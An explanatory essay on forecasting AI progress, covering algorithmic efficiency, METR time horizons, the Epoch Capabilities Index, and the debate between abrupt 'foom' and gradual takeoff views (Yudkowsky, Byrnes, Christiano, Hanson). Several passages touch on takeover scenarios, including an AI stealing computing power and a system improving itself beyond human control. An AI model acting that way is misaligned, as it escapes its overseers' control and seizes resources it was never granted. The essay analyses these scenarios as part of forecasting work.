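# Forecasting AI progress: sudden software breakthroughs, gradual gains and slowing subtasks

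## What forecasters measure when they speak of AI progress

Every long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) includes a guess about how fast its software will improve. Software here means the methods, code and training data behind an AI system, as opposed to the chips it runs on. Some forecasters expect a jump when someone finds a method far more efficient than today's. Others expect modest improvements to keep adding up at about the recent rate. Still others expect progress to slow, at least on many separate tasks, as researchers use up the easier gains.

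An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the best AI system scores 50 on an index with no upper limit, the top score has been rising by 2 points a year, and a system at 90 could do a human expert's job. At that rate, such a system is 20 years away. If one new method adds 20 points next week, the wait falls to 10 years. If the rate instead drops to 1 point a year, the wait grows to 40. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes a real forecast of this kind. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answer that the rest would take a century or more.

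Calculating a rate of progress by dividing points gained by time is easy, but it is hard to know what the points measure and whether a 2-point gain means the same thing at a score of 50 as at 80.

### Inputs, outputs and efficiency

The inputs to AI development are computation, data and research effort, and the output is capability. Forecasters track capability by scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with an agreed way of marking), the length of task a system can complete, or the cost of reaching a fixed result. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own use of AI in research, makes much the same division, with the research process as a stage between inputs and outputs. Separating the two helps forecasters avoid the common mistake of treating growth in inputs as growth in capability. A company that doubles its stock of chips has doubled an input, but its models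 may get much better, slightly better or no better as a result.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A 3x gain means reaching that level with one third of the computation. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training computation. The graph shows a rising line, and a better method shifts the line to the left because each level of capability takes less computation. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain.

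Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer uses 10 times as much computation as in the base year, with algorithms 3 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 30-fold. With the old algorithms, the developer would have needed 30 times the base-year computation to train an equally capable model.

This arithmetic assumes that the new line runs parallel to the old one. If the new line is steeper, the gain might be 3x for a small training run and 10x for a large one, so any figure for the efficiency gain must also state the scale. The gain is also hard to measure. An estimate needs each model's training computation, capability and release date, and developers often don't disclose the training computation. One common technique is to pick a fixed score and trace how the computation needed to reach it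 falls from model to model, but usually only a handful of models have any given score, so the slope is noisy. Calling the gain "algorithmic" is also imprecise, because most estimates include the computation saved by better training data.

### Time horizons

A score of 60% on a benchmark has no meaning outside that benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore measures task length by the time a skilled human needs, a unit people already understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

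*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest, such as picking out a particular kind of file from a list of names, took a person about a second, and the longest took 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, they estimated the length themselves. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers converted every result to a pass or a fail.

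The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 20 to 30 minutes at 80%.

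A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

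Estimates of how long a task takes humans also depend on which humans are timed. METR's testers started each task without knowing the surrounding code. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers.

Estimates for single models are imprecise. In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of this error is common to all models, because unusually easy test tasks lengthen every model's estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's position on it.

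Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans roughly 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. As models pass through that range, the time-horizon trend could steepen even if their abilities were improving no faster than usual.

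### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to cover a wider range by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The scale relies on overlap in the tests that models have taken. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, then A and C can be compared even though they never took the same test.

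Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of values together from the scores alone, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. It then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

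The slope has a large effect on how much a given gain in ECI raises a benchmark score. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The numbers 130 and 150 are arbitrary, but Epoch AI intends equal steps on the index to mean equal gains, so that a change in its slope over time indicates faster or slower progress. When Epoch launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing of the points comes from the statistical model and not from capability itself,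 much as the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 need not equal the gap between 115 and 130. The objection seems right. The index can still help forecasters spot a change of pace, but they have reason to check whether the change also appears on another measure. METR's time horizons are not a fully independent check, because they are among the 59 benchmarks that go into the ECI.

### Jumps in level and changes in slope

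A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) On the invented index, which rose 2 points a year, a gain of 20 points at once is a jump of ten years. If the 20 points arrive over a full year, 2 of them were expected anyway, so the jump is nine years. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as efficiency that has doubled every year, a sudden eightfold rise equals three doublings and is therefore a jump of three years. AI Impacts gives a real example from computer chess, where record ratings jumped by a little over five years in 2007.

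Years are a convenient unit for forecasting because, if the old rate resumes after a ten-year jump, every later milestone arrives ten years early. But the unit depends on the rate before the jump, so it can mislead when progress on a task had stalled. Had the index been rising by 0.1 points a year, the same 20 points would count as 200 years. When a quantity rises from zero for the first time, the jump is infinite by this definition, and AI Impacts excludes such cases. Forecasters also have to decide which past period counts as the trend, and AI Impacts says it does this by judgment.

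A jump in level is different from a change in slope, in which nothing leaps but the yearly gain becomes larger or smaller from then on. The invented index, starting from 50, shows how they diverge:

| Years from now | Old trend continues | 20-point jump, then old rate | No jump, rate triples | No jump, rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 72 | 56 | 51 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 55 |
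| 10 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 60 |

The jump leaves a fixed lead of 20 points over the old trend. The lead from the steeper slope starts at zero, matches the jump's after five years and keeps growing, so the slope matters more for forecasts of distant dates. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because one or two new results above the old line fit either reading. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), addresses this problem in discussing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump with no change in slope, but argues that its unreleased models rule out that reading.

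### Plateaus, saturation and averages

A plateau is a period in which the best result on a task barely improves. Saturation is a fault of the test, in which scores are so close to the maximum that they can no longer distinguish a better system. Both appear as flat lines on a chart, so a forecaster who mistakes saturation for a plateau will report a slowdown that never happened. Tests have the same fault at the bottom of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in presenting the method behind the ECI that a bad model and a far worse one will both score 0%.

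Together, these two blind spots can make steady progress look stalled or sudden. Suppose six successive models have ECIs of 120, 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170. With Epoch AI's values for ARC-AGI, their expected scores are about 0.5%, 4%, 25%, 72%, 96% and 99%. Anyone watching only that test would see a plateau, then a breakthrough, then another plateau, even though each model improved on the last by ten ECI points.

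Errors in a test can lower the highest achievable score. In the first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the error rate was 43% on the three easier tiers, so even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 57% on them. Epoch AI rescales such scores to the maximum achievable.

METR has also been running out of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which shifted its estimates for existing models somewhat. A progress report from METR (2026) the next month described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as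 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but a change in the trend that coincides with a change in the test is weak evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed.

Some plateaus are real, and a rising average can hide them. An index might average ten subtasks, meaning separately measured abilities such as recognising speech or launching a training run. If nine of them gain 5 points a year and the tenth gains nothing, the average still rises by 4.5 points a year. An average can also hide jumps. If each subtask gains 50 points in one year of a decade and nothing in the other nine, and each jumps in a different year, the average rises by 5 points every year. A smooth index is therefore compatible with abrupt progress on every task in it, and some of the disagreement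 between those who expect jumps and those who expect steady gains comes from looking at different levels of the same data.

Whether the stalled subtask matters depends on whether the forecast is about average success across subtasks or completion of the whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right, and an AI system succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth 20% of the time. Its average success rate across the steps is 91%. If the failures are independent, it completes the whole job about 18% of the time, and perfecting the other nine steps would raise that only to 20%.

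## The case for abrupt software breakthroughs

Forecasters who expect a jump usually believe that today's AI lacks something fairly small, and that whoever finds it will soon have a far more capable system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued along these lines since at least 2008, when he and Hanson debated on their blogs whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process nicknamed "foom". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a question of how much extra thinking a mind gets from more computing power or better algorithms, and how much further improvement that thinking produces. He proposed that each side write down its curve of return on investment, so that historical evidence could rule some curves out.

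Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the same issues in a long written exchange. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects gradual progress. His case is in the next section.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the most specific recent version of this case. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does. He expects that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots, will never found and run a large company unaided, but that AI built with a brain-like method eventually will. He expects the step from that method's first impressive result to superintelligence (AI that outdoes people in essentially every field) to take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. In contrast, he reads AI 2027, a forecast built around LLMs, as putting the same step at millions of person-years. He guesses that superintelligence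 is 5 to 25 years away, though he adds that nobody knows.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on AI that improves AI than Byrnes does. Byrnes thinks the jump would come even without it, because any AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be past the important threshold.

### A few missing insights

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's ability need not rise in step with the number of insights behind it. If a powerful AI depends on 20 insights, an earlier system with 19 of them might have 95% of its ability or almost none, depending on how the insights combine. In the ten-step job from the previous section, improving the one weak step from 20% to 99% would raise the success rate for the whole job from about 18% to 90%.

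His example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He argues that it broke the trend in playing strength, even though it added little to existing techniques and those techniques had developed smoothly.

Yudkowsky also compares AI to a nuclear pile. In a pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations it has about 45 left with a factor of 0.999, but about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. A difference of a fifth of a percent determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. Yudkowsky applies the comparison to self-improving AI in particular, where each improvement helps produce the next, but he thinks general intelligence may have a similar threshold.

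His main evidence is biological. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology, but they have nothing like 10% of the human effect on the world. Natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes, so the change in design between the two species must have been small. It still allowed humans to master nuclear physics, which had no part in their ancestors' survival. Byrnes argues similarly that the genome is too small to hold a very complicated learning algorithm. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as about 100 million repeating units running more or less one algorithm. Humans later invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

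Natural selection should enlarge brains only while the benefits of extra tissue outweigh its biological burden. Yudkowsky therefore takes the growth of hominid brains as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the wiring was improving. On this reading, better software made additional hardware more valuable, which matters for the argument below about spare computing power.

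Christiano answers that AI designers select for usefulness, which evolution did not, so they should reach useful intermediate systems that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replies that selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting other hominids still produced minds that could build a nuclear plant. He concludes that some small changes must have very wide effects, whatever the designer is aiming for.

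That reply seems sound but incomplete. The human brain is good evidence that a compact, very general learning method exists, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find it in finished form. Even a method with a short description can take a long time to find, and longer to get working. A critic commenting on Byrnes's post points out that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet researchers needed many years to get from that core to today's systems.

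It is also unclear whether LLMs lack the brain's method. Another commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter also notes that several rival designs match the transformer, the architecture behind LLMs, without clearly beating it, and infers that most gains come from scale. The similar performance fits that inference, but it also fits someone else's reply that the whole family of designs may share one limit, which is roughly what Byrnes believes.

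Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly, years after someone could have invented them. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Few people were looking for most of these ideas, so they are poor guides to a field on which companies spend billions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that has long carried a million-dollar prize. It shows that money and fame don't guarantee a quick discovery, even of an answer that might turn out to be elegant. But it is also a reason to doubt that anyone will find the missing insight soon.

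### Copying a finished program

A better program can run on every suitable machine as soon as its owner copies it there, whereas a better solar panel improves the world's electricity supply only as fast as factories can make it. Yudkowsky adds that a working artificial brain, unlike a human one, can be scaled up. Its owner could make it 100 times as large by using 100 times as many chips, and could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

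Byrnes's argument depends on copies of an AI being able to learn different jobs by doing them. Copying alone wouldn't be enough, since ordinary software can be copied too and most of it hasn't transformed the world. Today, putting AI to work in a new industry usually takes a separate development project. In Byrnes's example, a developer who wanted LLMs to run a restaurant might collect emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for training. Human owners do neither and learn the job by doing it. If one AI design could learn in the same way, each copy could pick up its own trade, much as eight billion people with basically one brain design do now. Forecasts would then no longer need to include the years that companies spend adapting AI to each use.

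Copies would still need time to learn, but Byrnes guesses that training from scratch to adult human level would take only a couple of weeks, because developers could speed up the process and run much of it in parallel.

The proponents expect deployment to be limited. Yudkowsky says that designing a vaccine takes about a day and that most of the remaining time goes to trials and permissions. In his scenario, the AI that ends the old order could also drive a car perfectly well, but regulators would only have approved the car a few years later. He therefore expects world economic output to stay on its trend until very late. Byrnes goes further and doubts that developers would release the new AI at all before it became superintelligent, since it would need little computing power and so little revenue to pay for it. If they are right, early signs of a breakthrough would appear in capability tests,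 perhaps only private ones, rather than in economic statistics.

If the insight is simple, competitors can also use it as soon as it leaks, and may already have most of it. Byrnes accepts this. He thinks the decisive work will come from researchers who openly publish their work on small experimental models, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train the system. Yudkowsky sees more of an advantage for one company. He thinks AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, succeeded because DeepMind had a skill at combining many known pieces that its rivals did not have.

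Competition alone does little to reduce the size of the jump. If ten laboratories found the finished method in the same week, none would have a lead, but the best available AI would still have jumped. The trend is smoother when rivals have partial versions in earlier years, which Christiano expects in a rich and crowded field where people have already taken the easy gains. In a later exchange from the same year, he and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put serious effort into the same problem. The case is relevant, but one result on video games can't settle how often a whole field overlooks something large.

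### Computing power that is waiting for a method

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power far larger than a newly found method needs. If there is an overhang, the argument for abruptness implies that the later the method is found, the bigger the jump will be.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reached this point by examining an older argument from hardware. Several AI researchers had reasoned that chips would soon match the brain cheaply and that software would follow within two decades, giving human-level AI before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if software were the bottleneck. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post on their talk, Sandberg concludes that an early "singularity" (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. If the software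 is ready first, the earliest human-level AI is barely affordable and the number of copies grows only as chips get cheaper, whereas if the chips are ready first, enormous numbers of copies can run on the first day.

A rough calculation illustrates how large the difference could be. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, but a commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* suggests that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ a second at its peak. If software achieves a third of that in practice, one H100 can run about one copy at human speed.

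In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents (all AI chips, converted into H100s by performance), according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Four years of growth at that rate is a factor of about 119, so the stock at the start of 2022 was roughly 126,000. The ownership data behind Epoch's *Hyperscalers control most compute* begin in 2022, so the table's 2016 figure is based on the assumption that the stock doubled every year between 2016 and 2022. The last row uses a projection from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*.

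| Method found in | H100-equivalents installed | Copies, if each needs one H100 | Copies, if each needs 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 (assumed) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| January 2022 | 126,000 | 126,000 | 126 |
| January 2026 | 15 million | 15 million | 15,000 |
| December 2027 (projected) | 100 million | 100 million | 100,000 |

A ten-year delay would have increased the AI workforce from the size of a large company to the size of a small country. The 2016 figure is uncertain. It would be about 11,000 copies if the stock grew by half each year before 2022, but only about 100 if it grew 3.3-fold each year throughout. Either way, a discovery ten years later would start with more than a thousand times as many copies. The table leaves out ordinary gaming cards, which were already plentiful in 2016. Byrnes thinks one such card would be enough both to run and to train a human-level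 AI, and he expects the world to have chips for hundreds of millions of copies. If he is right about gaming cards, the overhang in 2016 was much larger than the table suggests and has grown less since then.

Most of these chips are already in use, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and used them for research and for serving around a billion people. If OpenAI found the method and moved a tenth of its chips to it, the company could run about 170,000 copies. A small group would have to rent chips, and the price would rise once others understood why the group wanted them. Proponents can reply that 170,000 tireless experts would already be a shock, and that they might start by earning the money to run more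 copies. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that steals computing power.

A deeper problem, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is that a large stock of chips also makes the early, usually inefficient version of a method useful sooner. A critical commenter under Byrnes's post supposes that the first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to match top human experts. In that case, there would have been enough chips for only two copies in 2016, too few to matter, but there are enough for 15,000 in 2026. If researchers then improved the method's efficiency tenfold each year, the number of possible copies would rise from 15,000 to 15 million in three years, even with no new chips. That would be extremely fast progress, but people would see it coming. The commenter expects something like this, with a large cluster automating much of AI research more than a year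 before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

Byrnes replies that a gradual rise would need a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He argues that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they can draw on 100,000 existing neuroscience papers for the details. The commenter says efficiency is the bottleneck and doubts that researchers would work out the details so quickly. Neither has much direct evidence, because nobody has yet built the kind of system they are arguing about.

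Games give a little evidence about how much computation separates a skilled AI from a superhuman one. Byrnes says that getting AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games, to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it well beyond that took little extra work. The commenter puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations of human skill above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above, and estimates that closing this gap in Go took 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, the commenter expects each tenfold increase in computation to add only 1.2 standard deviations once systems match the best humans. At that rate, closing the same gap would take about 38,000 times as much computation.

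Whether a 38,000-fold increase is an obstacle depends on how many chips the method starts with. Byrnes imagines early training runs on about ten H100s. Scaling those up 38,000-fold would take 380,000 chips, less than a quarter of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. If the first skilled system instead takes 10,000 H100s, the same increase would require 380 million, about 25 times what the whole world had in January 2026. Developers would then have to wait for new chips or better algorithms, and progress would be more gradual. Much of the disagreement about overhangs therefore depends on how much computation the new method needs when it first works. Byrnes guesses about a thousandth of what GPT-4 took. He bases this on his views about what the brain computes, and doesn't defend it in the post.

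### A worse method that improves faster

The remaining argument is that a new method can start out worse than the old one, improve faster and overtake it. This doesn't require a finished insight or a sudden leap. Cars replaced horses in roughly this way. Breeders were still producing faster horses when cars were slow and unreliable, but cars had much more room to improve.

On the previous section's invented index, the best AI scores 50, gains 2 points a year and needs 90 to do an expert's job. A hypothetical new method scores 10 but gains 10 points a year.

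| Years from now | Old method | New method | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 58 | 50 | 58 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 62 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 66 | 90 | 90 |

The best score never jumps, but after year 5 it rises five times as fast, so AI can do the expert's job in year 8 instead of year 20. Someone watching only the leading system would have had no warning before year 5, but could have predicted years ahead that the weaker method would overtake it by tracking both. This is the most practical of the arguments for forecasters because it gives them something to measure before the change happens.

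Christiano agrees that new methods overtake old ones like this, and counts it as ordinary continuous progress. The remaining dispute is about when people start to invest in the new method. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation adds 5 points to the new method, and that developers eventually give it 1,000 times as much, for a gain of 15 points. If they wait until it matches the old method in year 5, the best score goes from 60 to 75 almost at once, a gain that would have taken seven and a half years at the old rate. If they invest in year 2, the new method goes from 30 to 45, still below the old method's 54, and overtakes it about a year later without any jump. The faster rate of progress then begins sooner than if they had waited.

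Christiano expects a new method to attract attention early. Byrnes disagrees. He argues that because LLMs can already do so much, a rival method will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something they can't. He expects its status shortly before the breakthrough to be like that of probabilistic programming today, a niche approach with a few uses and some enthusiasts. He also thinks a brain-like method would look useless for most of its development, because whatever kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from being impressive. LLMs became capable quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did in its games.

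His critic doubts that developers would use the new method on its own. They could train an early version on large amounts of human text, or combine it with an existing LLM, and so make it useful well before it worked by itself. Its progress would then appear as improvements to existing products. The critic also notes that AI took many years to pass through the range of human ability in chess and Go, and that programs using human play and rules of thumb got fairly close to the best humans.

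The possibility of hybrids seems to deserve more weight than Byrnes gives it, since companies have good reason to try them. But hybrids would help only if the two methods fit together, and a new method may gain little from parts of an old one. The warning sign for forecasters is a method that scores poorly today, costs little to run, and gains more than the leading systems do from each year of work or each tenfold increase in computation. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a method with this kind of promise "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems (Muehlhauser 2012).

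## The case for continuing gradual progress

Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, doubt that a method promising enough to transform the world would stay obscure until it was ready to do so. They agree less about timing. Hanson thinks human-level AI is at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Christiano expects very fast change once AI contributes heavily to its own development.

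*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) made the disagreement testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" scenario is far outside modern experience.

### A slightly worse version comes first

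Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds it earlier. A slightly worse version of world-transforming AI would still change the world a great deal. The most powerful systems should therefore arrive in an economy that their predecessors have already disrupted.

He also makes an economic argument. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement in the published exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. If the final system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, some system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first.

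Yudkowsky objects that an invention's precursors often have almost none of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No earlier currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions.

AI Impacts answers examples of this kind by looking for a broader measure that people already cared about. The first aeroplane achieved powered flight, but it flew neither far nor fast, so it barely improved transport. Bitcoin's first transactions were likewise a negligible share of the world's payments. If a new ability is important enough to revolutionise the economy, it should also cause a jump in an older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare. This answer works well for aeroplanes but is less reassuring about AI, because a system good enough to do most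 jobs might cause one of these rare jumps.

### Investment takes the easy gains early

Christiano is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost. People look hard for such opportunities, so few should remain in a well-funded field. He accepts that a single project may improve suddenly when its programmers learn a trick they had been missing, but this rarely happens to the best project in the world, which has usually picked up the known tricks already.

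Christiano thinks AlphaGo broke the trend in Go because the effort put into the problem jumped. One programmer had done most of the work on Zen, an earlier Go program, whereas DeepMind used a large team. Even so, he thinks the jump was worth only a few years of progress. On this view, as spending on AI grows, there should be fewer chances to produce such jumps by suddenly increasing effort.

Investment should also smooth out the jumps that thresholds cause, at least in value for money. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump, although bullet speed might. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since explosive power per unit of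 mass jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump with it. A benchmark score is more like bullet speed than value for money, so it could jump even if this argument is right.

The argument also depends on how fast spending grows. In 2021, Christiano estimated spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected trillions before AI took off. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field went from spending $100 billion in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, since a sudden increase in spending can pay for many improvements at once.

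A profitable lead can also survive for some time in a field full of capable companies. Christiano believed in 2021 that Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost, and admitted he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for that market. He reasonably attributed Nvidia's lead to the small sums at stake in earlier years, but competition still hadn't removed it.

Byrnes could accept all of this about LLMs and still expect a jump, because he thinks the decisive method lies where few companies are looking. If so, the billions of dollars spent on LLMs are weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone has explored the alternatives. Christiano doubts that a technique could be very useful for general problem-solving but useless for what people already do with machine learning. If he is right, companies have a reason to find such a technique early.

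### Many small innovations

Hanson frames the dispute as one about "lumpiness", or whether progress comes in large chunks or a steady stream. In the 2008 debate he argued against the idea that one small team's AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He could imagine explosive growth, for instance from copies of human brains running on computers, but expected it to spread through the economy. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls that Marx and Engels expected a single monopolist to dominate each industry, and considers how concentrated the supply of AI services might become.

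Hanson has also proposed a test based on citations. Bigger advances gather more citations, so if AI research were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he says that such a pattern in recent machine learning could change his mind, as could two very large advances in a row. He told AI Impacts that progress is not lumpy in any academic field by this measure, and that studies of innovation find mostly small improvements with an occasional bigger one.

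Citations are only a rough guide to how much a paper matters. They reflect what academics notice, and companies can keep their best methods secret. A paper with ten times the citations of another may have had a thousand times the effect. Citation data therefore support the claim that AI research resembles other research more strongly than the claim that no single paper could matter enormously.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson calls three things rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A sudden takeover by one project's AI would seem to need all three. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. They probably aren't independent, since an AI that improves abilities broadly might also improve itself and so cause a lumpy advance.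 If the first two always occurred together, the chance would rise to 1 in 100.

Small improvements also average out. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations, each of which made training about 14% faster on average. If one average innovation had been twice as good, the total would have been about 17-fold, and a forecaster watching the total would not have noticed a break. The averaging only works if no innovation is far larger than the rest. A single tenfold gain would stand out, and the two sides dispute, among other things, whether such gains occur.

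Scaling laws give the gradual view another kind of support. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that links a model's error in predicting its data to the computation used in training:

error = a × C^(−b)

C is the training computation, and a and b are constants for a given method. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the error by 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by 29%. The error never drops suddenly along this curve. Christiano applied this to Codex, an early OpenAI system that writes code, in the exchange with Yudkowsky. He thought the first version was nearly useless and expected each doubling of scale or year of research to make it somewhat better. He said a jump depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after the point where it would be a very big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before.

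However, a scaling law describes only one method. A new method can have a lower a or a higher b, which the old curve does not predict.

### AI Impacts on the arguments for a jump

AI Impacts examines eleven arguments that AGI will cause or follow a jump in progress. It starts from a low base rate because, when it wrote the page, it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. It finds none of the arguments convincing but considers the question open.

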